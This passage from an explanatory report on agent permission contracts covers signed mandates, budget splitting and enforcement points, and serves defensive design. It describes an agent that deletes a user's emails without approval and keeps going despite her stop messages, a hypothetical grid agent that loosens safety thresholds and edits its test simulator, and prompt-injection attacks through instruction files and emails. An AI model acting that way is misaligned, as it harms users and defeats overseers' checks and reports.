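Larger jobs may leave more room for such gaps. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' pass rates on tests they can see and on hidden tests that combine the same features in realistic ways. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the difference between the two rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. Some of that difference could come from ordinary mistakes in combining features, so it is only a rough measure of gaming.

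### What a contract can do about wrong aims

A principal might hope to avoid these problems by stating the goal more fully. Marklund and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V ‖ v)

Here r\* is what the designer wants, r̂ is the stated objective, and the left side is the information in bits that r̂ carries about r\*. V is the lowest acceptable average result, and v is close to what an agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated objective. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as v falls further below V. The term p is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If p is small, the objective has to identify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be unreachable.

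The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers used. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million, it is only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount for a coding agent by supposing that a single outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the designer must specify millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, although a second version allows for groups of similar outcomes.

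The theorem concerns agents that fully optimise an objective defined by outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that current models do not explicitly do this after training, but leave open whether they might behave as if they did. In a contract, the theorem applies most directly to the goal term. Limits and permissions apply to actions, so they can restrict an agent without a full description of good outcomes.

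Suppose an enforcement point never lets through a sequence of actions outside D\*, the set that the contract permits. If H(x, w) is the harm that sequence x does in circumstances w, then

harm ≤ the largest H(x, w) for any x in D\* and any w that can arise

This bound does not depend on the agent's aims. In the staffing example, suppose the agent may assign the two unassigned hours to any of the three tasks but may not move any others. An agent that aimed to harm the principal could at worst leave the hours unassigned, which keeps utility at 2.89. An agent that shared the principal's aims would divide them so that all three tasks had equal time, which gives 3.61. An agent told to maximise time with customers would get 3.40. The contract addresses only part of the specification problem, because the result still depends on the agent's aims within the range the contract sets.

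An agent can cause serious harm while keeping to the contract if its job gives it the means. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

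A designer who recognises the danger can forbid either action, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. Restricting the agent to editing the billing code would prevent both actions. But if the utility company wants the agent to maintain the code that controls shutdowns, the agent needs permission to edit it, and an enforcement point won't be able to distinguish some harmful edits from ordinary maintenance.

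Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some degree of constraint lets an agent with an imperfect objective do better than the designer's starting point. The proof doesn't apply directly to contracts, because the constraint in their model pulls the agent towards its default behaviour, whereas a contract excludes particular actions. It also doesn't identify the right degree of constraint. The grid's operator would have to decide, for instance, whether the agent may change safety thresholds itself or only propose changes for an engineer to make.

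## Testing a draft before it is fixed

An operator who is unsure whether an agent should change safety thresholds or only propose changes can test both drafts on a copy of the system, where mistakes do little harm. The trial should check whether each draft is sufficient, meaning the agent can finish the task within it, and tight, meaning it allows nothing the task does not need. In the rebooking example, a draft that lets the agent search for fares but not hold one is insufficient, and one that gives the agent the airline's full booking tool, which can also cancel tickets, is not tight.

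### Sufficiency and tightness

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, states sufficiency in terms of sets. If T is the set of operations the task requires and A(F) is the set that a grant F permits, F is sufficient when

T ⊆ A(F)

Everything in A(F) that is not in T is excess. A drafter has to test for both insufficiency and excess, because a draft can be free of insufficiency simply by permitting everything, or of excess by permitting nothing.

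*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models write such permissions. For each of 120 realistic command-line tasks, the model must write a policy that states which files an agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the reference permissions for each task, and programs check whether the task succeeds under the model's policy and whether an attack does. Xu describes the scoring target as the smallest policy that suffices.

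Leading models often left out permissions the task needed while granting access that was unnecessary or sensitive, so telling a model to be stricter or more generous cannot fix both faults. Giving the models more time to reason did not help either. Each became more consistent in its own kind of error, with some writing broad policies and others writing ones too tight to finish the job.

Yan and colleagues had more success when they split the work into two steps. The model first simulated the task step by step and listed everything it would need, then checked whether the task justified each entry and whether the entry was sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. A person drafting a contract can follow the same two steps.

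Counting entries treats permission to read a holiday calendar and permission to read a password file as equal. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, instead score authority from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect and persistence. On each dimension, the excess is

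max(authority used − authority required, 0)

A task that asks only for a suggested patch doesn't require editing files, so any attempt to edit one counts as excess, even if the system blocks it. People have to judge how much access each task requires. The score also measures what an agent tried to do during a trial, so a cautious agent could score well under a draft that permits far too much.

### Removing permissions one at a time

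A drafter can look for unnecessary permissions by removing one and seeing whether the agent still finishes the job. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents. An attacker can add a line to such a file telling the agent, for example, to upload an archive to an outside server before it renames a function. A language model first turns this instruction into separate permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia then runs the job once with all the permissions and once more for each permission, with only that one removed, so n permissions require n + 1 runs. Every run starts from the same copy of the project, and the agent still sees the instruction to upload.

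Permission p is unnecessary for the job if

Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y⁻ᵖ) ∧ A(C⁻ᵖ) ⊊ A(C)

Y and Y⁻ᵖ are the results with and without p, and both must pass the same tests. A(C) and A(C⁻ᵖ) are the operations that the two setups allow, so the last condition requires that removing p takes away some access. For example, an agent that may read a whole folder can still read the archive in it after losing its separate permission for that file, so its success would not show whether it needed the archive.

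Aletheia flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. The harmless files took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 each. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and the same renaming job throughout. Cases like uploading an archive are fairly easy because uploading has nothing to do with renaming a function. The low rate of false alarms may also depend on the access that every run received for ordinary development work, because a permission that duplicates this access can never count as unnecessary.

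A permission that the agent needs only when something goes wrong is harder to test. The sample rebooking contract allows the agent to release its hold on a fare if escalation fails. In a trial where a manager answers promptly, the agent never uses that permission, so it would appear unnecessary. The drafter therefore needs trial jobs that go wrong, such as one where the manager never replies.

Two permissions can each be unnecessary only while the other remains, as when an agent has two editing tools and needs one of them. Aletheia restores each permission before testing the next, so it does not find the smallest set. A drafter who wants a smaller contract can leave out each unneeded permission while testing the rest. This also takes n + 1 runs, but the order of the tests determines which editing tool remains.

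A failed run does not prove that the agent needed the missing permission, because the agent may have chosen a poor plan. Suppose an agent finishes a job 80% of the time with or without a permission. It will fail a single run without it 20% of the time, but if the runs are independent, it will fail three in a row only 0.8% of the time. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on 89 tasks under three levels of restriction, with three runs for each combination. It also checked that the tasks were solvable under the strictest level, to distinguish a model's failure from a restriction that made the task impossible. A drafter can make the same check by doing the job by hand with only the permissions in the draft.

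This method does not work for limits, because an agent never needs a limit to finish its job. The drafter can instead remove the limit and check whether any new actions become possible. If none do, the other terms already rule out everything the limit was meant to prevent.

A task may have several possible drafts, each with no unneeded permissions. Xu examined Microsoft's and Google's published tables of permissions for their online services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google resource tasks had no single smallest grant. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates do not measure how often deployed agents face this problem.

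In one example, an agent has to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One permission that would be enough covers 286 operations across 10 services and allows writing. Another covers 565 operations across 27 services but allows only reading. A principal who mainly fears damage to data would choose the read-only permission, and one who mainly fears leaks might choose the narrower one.

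Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient grants. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions they picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### Rewording the contract

If two wordings mean the same thing to the principal, they should permit the same actions. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring how much the delegation envelope, the set of actions the agent may take without asking, changes when someone rewords the contract:

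S = 1 − E[ μ(D △ D′) / μ(D ∪ D′) ]

D is the envelope under the original wording, and D′ is the envelope under a new one. D △ D′ contains the actions that only one wording allows, and D ∪ D′ contains those that at least one allows. μ is the size of a set, which can be a simple count, and E is the average over the rewordings tried.

Suppose a drafter tries 100 candidate actions. The first wording allows 40 and the second 44, with 36 in common. The two sets together hold 48 actions, of which 12 differ, so stability is 1 − 12/48 = 0.75. (Armesto and Kolb's summary table of metrics omits the subtraction. That version would give 0.25, and lower figures would be better.)

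The 52 actions that both wordings refuse do not affect the score, so adding obviously forbidden actions cannot raise it. But adding 52 obviously permitted actions would raise stability to 0.88, with the same 12 actions still in dispute. The list of those 12 is more useful to a drafter than the score. It might show that "keep the same cabin" allows a more flexible economy ticket but "do not change the class" does not, because airlines also use "class" for types of fare.

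Armesto and Kolb's definition also allows small rewordings that change the meaning, such as lowering the cap from 200 to 100. These should change the envelope, so it is better to test them separately and check that the right actions change. Armesto and Kolb expect the envelope's size and stability, together with the agent's compliance, to predict success in deployment better than the accuracy of the agent's answers does, but nobody has tested this hypothesis yet.

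### Translating the principal's words

A contract can also be stable because a model misreads every wording in the same way. This matters most when a language model translates the principal's sentences into the formal terms that an enforcement point applies.

A drafter should check every translation, because a rule generator can omit necessary constraints. Wang, Li and Tian cite one that missed nearly 30% of them. If each of a contract's five limits independently had a 71% chance of surviving translation, all five would survive only 18% of the time. These figures cover only omissions, so any misstated or invented constraints would be additional errors.

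A conventional program can check that the formal text is well formed, but well-formed text can still be wrong. *Reparo* (2026) uses language models to write access policies from the contents of software repositories. It measures how often the policy language's own checker accepts the result and, separately, how often the policy's decisions agree with independently generated tests. It also examines how reliable those tests are, since a mistaken test could make a correct policy appear wrong.

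A proof about the formal text cannot reveal a wrong translation either. Suppose the principal wants the whole trip to cost at most 200 more, but the model writes a condition φ that allows 200 more for each flight. A proof can establish that the enforcement point never lets through an action that violates φ. If the agent then books two flights that each cost 150 more, the trip exceeds the principal's limit by 100, but the proof is still valid because it doesn't cover the principal's original sentence. To include that sentence, someone would first have to translate it into formal terms, and they could make the same mistake again.

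Aletheia's proofs have the same limit. They show that a successful run did not use the access that Aletheia removed, but they assume the permissions the model extracted are correct. Aletheia therefore checks separately whether the instruction file supports each extracted permission and whether any are missing.

### Reviewing cases near the boundary

A principal who cannot read φ can still decide what should happen to a particular booking. The drafter prepares cases just inside and just outside the intended envelope, asks the principal about each, and then runs them through the formal contract. The table shows the results for the faulty translation, in which the cap applies to each flight.

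| Case | What the principal wants | Result under the faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| One domestic flight, same cabin, 200 more | Hold the fare | Hold the fare |
| One domestic flight, same cabin, 201 more | Ask | Ask |
| Two domestic flights, same cabin, 100 more each | Hold the fares | Hold the fares |
| Two domestic flights, same cabin, 101 more each | Ask | Hold the fares |
| One international flight, same cabin, 50 more | Ask | Ask |
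| One domestic flight, higher cabin, 50 more | Ask | Ask |

The first two cases are as close to the cap as possible, but they do not reveal the mistake because the two readings agree when there is only one flight. The fourth case does reveal it, so a drafter has to vary facts that are not in the sentence, such as the number of flights.

The principal should answer before seeing the result, because they may just agree if "hold the fares" is already filled in. People in the approval studies approved many unsafe actions when they only had to accept or refuse a request.

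If two models translate the same sentence separately, a program can look for test cases by searching for actions that one version allows and the other refuses, and the principal has to judge only those. This would not catch a mistake that both models make. In their plan for a benchmark, Armesto and Kolb suggest also creating cases by changing one part of a contract while the request still looks ordinary. For the rebooking, the travel policy might be out of date, the usual search tool might be off limits, or the user's role might permit drafting a change but not making it.

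Test cases work best in pairs. *SudoBench* contains 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair use the same prompt, but the authorisation differs, so the agent should comply in one and refuse in the other. An agent that always refuses gets half the scenarios right but never a whole pair. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a different benchmark, also called AuthBench, with 100 user tasks and 634 calls that each depart from a task in a specific way. It includes vague and precise versions of the same tasks. The system should allow the calls that the precise version implies, and ask the user when the request is too vague to determine whether a call is allowed. Both benchmarks test agents or authorisation systems, so they do not show how many drafting errors a principal would find by using paired cases.

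After correcting the cap to cover the whole trip, the drafter needs to repeat some of the tests. Armesto and Kolb prove that if every revised condition implies the old one, the new envelope lies inside the old one. The stricter cap therefore cannot allow anything new, but it could make the draft insufficient. The proof does not cover revisions that add tools, roles or actions, so after such a revision the drafter must also recheck for excess.

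### Situations outside the tests

Suppose the corrected draft gives the right result in 100 cases. If these were a random sample of the jobs the agent will do, a contract that is wrong 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a thousand rebookings a month, that error rate would mean about thirty wrong decisions a month.

Drafters seldom have a random sample of situations, because they mostly test ones they have thought of. Testing the draft on last year's rebookings would add some cases that nobody would have invented. But if the airline changed its system last week so that a new hold cancels the existing ticket, none of those records would reflect the change, and the draft would pass.

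## Keeping the agent, and agents it hires, from changing the contract

A principal who has tested a draft contract needs the agent to work under that exact text until the job ends. Terms given only in the prompt are part of the context, the text a language model processes each time it chooses a step, and the context changes as the agent works.

### Terms that exist only in the context

A model's context has a maximum length, so on a long job the software that runs the model may replace older material with a summary. Developers call this compaction, and the summary can omit a limit on what the agent may do. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, described a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. She had connected it to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox.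 Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite messages she sent from her phone, until she reached the computer and stopped it by hand. Whether or not her explanation is right, an email tool that required her approval for each deletion would have blocked the deletions, regardless of what the context contained.

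A model can break terms that are still in its context. It may follow something it reads later, like the banner that recommended business class to Alice, or it may reinterpret a term, for instance by taking "same cabin" to include premium economy because the airline lists both under "economy". Repeating the terms at every step keeps them in the context but doesn't prevent either failure. Ye and Tan likewise treat a budget stated in a prompt as best-effort, since models often exceed tight budgets.

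Passing work between agents adds further risks. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, give the example of Microsoft's Agent Framework, which by default passes the full conversation from each agent to the next. If a developer configures it to pass only the previous agent's response, a limit stated at the start may never reach the third agent. Each agent may also read a vague term a little more loosely than the last. A compromised agent in the middle can rewrite a budget even if connections are encrypted, because it has to decrypt the message to work on it.

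The prompt should still contain the terms, since an agent without them would waste time proposing actions that the enforcement point blocks. But the enforcement point needs its own copy that the agent cannot edit.

### Storing and signing the text

A principal can fix the text in six steps:

1. The drafter adds an expiry time, an identifying number and the identity of the agent that may use the contract. These have to be in the text before anyone signs it, or the agent could alter them later.
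2. A program puts the contract into one exact form, for example by sorting the fields alphabetically and removing unneeded spaces. Otherwise two copies with the same terms could look different to a computer.
3. The program computes a hash, a short number that depends on every character of the text. Changing the cap from 200 to 2,000 changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one.
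4. The principal signs the hash with a private key that the agent cannot use.
5. The program stores the text and signature where the enforcement point can read them and the agent cannot write.
6. Whenever the enforcement point uses the contract, it recomputes the hash and checks the signature and the expiry time.

If H is the hash function, s the signature and c′ the copy in use, the enforcement point accepts c′ only if

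Verify(public key, H(c′), s) = true and current time < expiry time

Signing the contract matters once its text passes through other companies' systems or through the agent itself. If the contract never leaves one well-protected machine, a signature adds little, because the agent already cannot change the stored copy.

The fourth step fails if the agent can operate the signing program. An agent with control of the principal's desktop might open that program and approve a new contract, so the principal needs a separate device or a fingerprint check.

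A contract's signature remains valid after the principal replaces the contract, so an agent could present an old version with a cap of 500 when the current cap is 200. A short expiry time limits how long this can work. *Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026) puts the terms in a signed "intent token", and its sample token expires after eight hours. The protocol also adds a registry of revoked contracts, which agents check every five seconds by default and should check again immediately before a high-stakes action. If they cannot reach the registry, they must stop unless the contract allows a grace period.

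Haberkamp's text is an individual Internet-Draft, one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not itself a standard. The July 2026 version is intended only for "informational" status and expires on 3 January 2027. It requires every token to carry a seal crediting Haberkamp and gives her the final say over the standard vocabulary of task categories, which other organisations may be reluctant to accept.

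### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is what the principal meant. The traveller who approved a cap of 500 taken from an airline's web page had the wrong cap in the contract, and a signature would protect that cap from correction as well as from tampering.

In Haberkamp's example, a chief financial officer asks an assistant to move idle balances above $10 million into short-term treasuries, and a sub-agent starts eleven wire transfers totalling $340 million. Haberkamp promises that the draft's tokens will make it possible to tell, "with cryptographic precision", whether such a transfer fits what the officer meant or only what the officer said. But the draft treats the officer's sentence as informational and enforces only the structured fields. In the sample token for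 a similar instruction, those fields cap each transaction at $50 million and set no cap on the total, although the format has an optional field for one. The eleven transfers average about $31 million, so all of them could satisfy the token regardless of how many the officer expected.

A signature on the contract also does not prove that an action complied with it. In Haberkamp's draft, the acting agent signs a log entry stating whether each action stayed within bounds. That signature proves that the agent made the statement, but Haberkamp acknowledges that it does not replace an independent check of the action against the terms.

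For an amount, the comparison can be conclusive, because the bank's records show afterwards what the agent spent. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that nothing comparable confirms what the user intended. A user may be content with a result other than the one they wanted, or may complain only because they dislike how things turned out. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of a shopper who authorises a holiday for under $3,000. The shopper has approved a sum, but the agent may still choose a nonrefundable fare, add insurance and split the trip into several charges.

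### Payment mandates

Payment companies have done much of the recent work on signed contracts, because banks and merchants need evidence that a customer authorised a purchase. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose signed contracts are called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. A customer who won't be present for the purchase signs "open" versions that state conditions, and the agent later produces "closed" versions for a specific purchase.

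AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of limited-edition gold sneakers for $199. With the customer absent, the process works as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts open mandates that list the acceptable items and merchants and the payment conditions.
2. A separate program, the trusted surface, displays the terms, confirms the customer's identity and signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another program cannot use them without the matching private key.
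3. The customer leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain the hash of the merchant's signed cart.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment mandates and issues a token. The merchant compares the cart with the customer's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart.

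AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, so the trusted surface must not use a language model and every required check must run in conventional code. This protects the signature, but the shopping agent still drafts what the customer sees. In one variant, the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the customer's. The signature then shows that the provider vouches for the approval, so the merchant has to trust the provider's account of what the customer did.

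The conditions can be fairly exact. In another example in the documentation, the customer wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with both pairs of shoes or without the socks fails. The documentation's request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for under $1,000 is harder to turn into conditions. The budget is a number, but the two conditions defined for checkout mandates cover only merchants and items. Someone would have to list the acceptable seats, or the merchant could ask the customer to come back and confirm.

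AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, and the sample mandate lasts one hour. One hour would be too short for an instruction to buy shoes when the price falls below $100, which might take months. The specification also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate a second time unless the first attempt was rejected. Because the agent is responsible for following this rule, a merchant or credential provider that wants protection against a faulty agent should keep its own list of used mandates.

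Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* uses a similar chain of signed credentials and lets the holder reveal only the fields each party needs. Mastercard developed it with Google and published a draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, VI binds the amount, merchant and time window, but carries the customer's open-ended instructions without claiming to enforce them. The paper finds the engineering sound but objects to the name, as it does to the word "verified".

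Neither format is a finished standard. AP2 has a published specification and sample code, and Fintech News Singapore reported that Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, announced in April 2026 that it would use both formats as a starting point for specifications it is still developing. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, is working on a way for banks and merchants to look up what a customer authorised.

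American Express published its own framework in October 2026, with no live integrations at the time. The company also plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by agent errors. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that this protection may not cover purchases where the intent is subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. The card issuer would receive a signed record of that request, but the record would not help it decide whether the agent had made a mistake.

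### Contracts for sub-agents

AP2 leaves the transfer of mandates from one shopping agent to another outside its current scope. Haberkamp's draft covers it with one rule, which is that an agent may give a sub-agent a narrower contract than its own but never a wider one. For every contract that an agent (the parent) issues to a sub-agent (the child), five conditions must hold:

- The child's contract expires no later than the parent's.
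- It allows fewer further levels of delegation. At zero, the child may act but may not hire anyone.
- Its task category and resources lie within the parent's.
- Its bounds on amounts and times lie within the parent's.
- It keeps all the parent's prohibitions and may add more.

If every contract permits only what the one above it permits, even the tenth agent in a chain stays within the terms that the principal signed. Any recipient can check this by comparing the contracts, without contacting the principal. The sub-agent must also refuse instructions from the agent that hired it if they fall outside its contract. Haberkamp writes that this guarantees protection if the hiring agent is compromised, but a language model may fail to refuse, so the guarantee depends on an enforcement point at the sub-agent's tools.

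The conditions don't cover the plain-language description of the goal. A parent agent could therefore narrow every field correctly and still tell a hotel agent to book the wrong city.

### Splitting a budget

Narrowing means comparing each sub-agent's contract with that of the agent that hired it, but enforcing a budget also requires checking the sub-agents' combined limits. Suppose a principal gives a travel agent 2,000 for a trip, and the agent hires one sub-agent for flights and one for the hotel. If it gives each a limit of 1,500, both contracts are narrower than its own, but together they allow 3,000. Haberkamp's rule does not limit the total across sub-agents.

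Ye and Tan supply one. If B is the parent's budget, bᵢ is the amount given to sub-agent i, and r is a reserve, the parent must keep

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + r ≤ B

They suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and, when the parent can estimate how demanding each task is, dividing the rest in proportion. If the parent keeps 200 in reserve and weights flights twice as heavily as the hotel, the flight agent receives 1,200 and the hotel agent 600. Unspent money returns to the reserve when a sub-agent finishes.

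| Event | Flights | Hotel | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent divides the budget | 1,200 | 600 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Flight agent finishes after spending 1,050 | 1,050 | 600 | 350 | 2,000 |
| Hotel agent asks for 700, and the parent agrees | 1,050 | 700 | 250 | 2,000 |
| Hotel agent finishes after spending 680 | 1,050 | 680 | 270 | 2,000 |

In the third row, the hotel agent cannot raise its own limit, so the parent issues a new contract for 700. The parent also cancels the old contract, since otherwise the hotel agent would hold contracts totaling 1,300. If the hotel agent passes 250 to a sub-agent, it has 450 of the 700 left to spend.

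Enforcing the total also requires a shared record. A hotel that receives the contract for 700 can confirm that it is narrower than the parent's 2,000, but it can't tell from those two contracts how much the flight agent holds. Someone has to record every amount the parent has given out and refuse any new contract that would push the total over the budget. Recipients can therefore no longer check everything independently, which loses part of the advantage of these contracts.

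Ye and Tan tested the rule with a chain of three research agents that shared 100,000 tokens on each of 50 topics. The amounts allocated never exceeded the total. However, one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor counts usage only after each model call. A reserve of 10% to 15% would not have covered that overrun.

### When a correct refusal strands the user

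*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes a hypothetical tenant whose assistant may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send only the documents that the application requires. The tenant loses the deposit if the application fails. The assistant pays, then passes the paperwork to the letting agency's own agent, which demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds the permission and ends the process. No term has been broken, but the tenant loses both the flat and the deposit and receives only an error message. A person dealing with the agency could have objected, asked for a manager or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

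The paper proposes attaching a remedy to each permission that can cause the user a loss. Database designers have long paired each step of a transaction with another that undoes it, and some agent systems now include such pairs in their plans. But the letting agency's agent receives only the signed permission, not the assistant's plan, so the paper would put the remedy in the permission. An example is an instruction to release a held payment if the application stops. The proposal does not settle who must carry out the remedy when the agents belong to different companies.

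The assistant could also send an estimate of how well an action fits the tenant's wishes, but the paper advises against sending the number alone. A score of 0.95 means little to the agency without the conversation behind it, and sending the conversation would expose the tenant's private information. The receiving agent should ignore a score it cannot assess.

If mistakes are easy to undo and failed attempts disappear unnoticed, developers might let agents guess more often, so the paper proposes counting every reversal against the agent that caused it. It presents this risk as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in such systems.

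A remedy written into a token can't recover a forfeited deposit. The paper therefore argues that the system should, before the process ends, show the tenant what it has completed, what it can undo and what the tenant will lose, and let the tenant choose. But the tenant may be asleep when the agency's agent makes its demand. To prepare for this, the contract can forbid the assistant to pay until the agency has listed the documents it will require. It can also state which loss to accept if the tenant doesn't answer in time, such as giving up the deposit rather than sending the bank history.

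## Enforcing the contract at each action

A term that forbids the tenant's assistant from sending the bank history cannot reliably stop it if the assistant can use a route the enforcement point does not check. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires every access to a protected object to be checked. For an agent, the checks must cover every tool, account and file through which it could reach the object, and every program it starts.

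### Every route to the protected thing

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, apply the principle to an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to an approver. The agent cannot use the email service itself. Only a separate program, the executor, can do that, and the work proceeds in four steps:

1. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date.
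2. The agent plans with the summary. It can pass the number along but cannot use it to retrieve the invoice.
3. The agent proposes sending the invoice to the approver. The gateway adds who is asking and in which session, and a policy engine approves or refuses that exact request.
4. The executor confirms that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not served before. Only then does it fetch the invoice and send it.

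If the agent changes the recipient after step 3, the request no longer matches the approval, so the executor refuses it. Without this check, the agent could carry out a different action from the one the policy engine approved.

The gateway is there because an agent that has read a secret can repeat it in its answer or pass it to another agent, and a check on outgoing emails will miss both. Ma and Schmid ran 496 cases from AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private data. An unprotected agent leaked something in 94% of them. An agent protected by a system called Faramesh leaked just as often, although Faramesh had stopped every attack in another benchmark, which tests for unauthorised actions. An agent protected by SecureClaw leaked in 3% of cases. SecureClaw's summaries still release some information by design, so a drafter has to decide what they may contain.

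Ma and Schmid assume complete mediation, meaning that nothing can act on the outside world or read sensitive data without going through the gateway and the executor. The program that checks requests cannot confirm this assumption. If a file the agent can read contains a forgotten password, the agent could use it to bypass these checks, and the enforcement point's log would still look normal. A principal should therefore list the credentials the agent can reach before relying on the log.

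An enforcement point that receives every request still needs a way to decide which ones to allow.

### Rules and plans fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside text. According to *ToolFence* (2026), one model turns the user's request into a short program, and a restricted interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from and what the agent may do with it. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, a second, isolated model reads the text and returns a structured value, such as a date or a price.

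For the rebooking, the program might fetch the booking, search for flights that arrive before the meeting, and place a hold on the cheapest one under the cap. If an airline's page contains an instruction to buy a business ticket, the isolated model might report a wrong fare, but the page cannot add a purchase to the program.

This protection requires the planning model to write the program without access to any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the tool descriptions therefore have to give the output format in advance. Its researchers had to add those formats for two benchmarks, which they regard as a modest, one-time job. Better documentation does not help when the steps depend on what the agent finds. For example, "Do what Alice's email asks" cannot become a complete program before someone opens the email.

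*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses that kind of task as its main example. Progent checks each call against rules about tool names and arguments and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. A conventional program then checks whether each change permits anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, but changes that widen them need approval.

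In the example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

- At first, the rules allow only a search for that email.
- The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The new rules add tools for reading email and posting on Slack, so they need approval.
- The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the rules narrow to allow posts to that name only.
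- One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the hostile text also fools the model that writes the rules, its proposal to allow sending email counts as a widening and waits for approval.

Each time the principal approves a widening of the rules, they amend the contract. Only 6% of the rule changes needed such an amendment in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks in which outside text is meant to redirect the agent. But if the principal sets Progent to approve every widening automatically, the contract is no longer fixed. A principal who approves by hand may be judging a request prompted by a stranger's text.

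*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that it covers tool calls but not what the agent writes to its user. *Bounded Agents* shows how coarse rules fail. Its tests inserted a malicious call right after the agent's first legitimate one, to measure enforcement separately from the model's own resistance. The paper attributes 14 of the failures, or 78%, to attacks that used the same type of action as the task. If a task involves paying a bill, for instance, a rule that allows "payments" also allows a payment to the wrong account, so the rule has to name the account.

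#### Protection gained and tasks lost

Shi, He and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while preserving the agent's usefulness. In tests by Ma and Schmid on the same benchmark, SecureClaw cut that share from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Both teams tested their own systems, so these results need independent confirmation.

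*SecureGARD* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested CaMeL and a simpler defence that only restricts which tools the agent can use. It used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more dynamic tasks. Each cell gives the results with two different underlying models.

| Defence | Benchmark | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 30.3% and 29.1% | 0.7% and 0% |
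| Restricted tools | AgentDojo | 59.5% and 53.1% | 9.0% and 0.8% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Restricted tools | AgentDyn | 6.7% and 0% | 6.2% and 0% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed fewer than a third of the tasks. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded against it, but it also completed no tasks, so the attack result means little.

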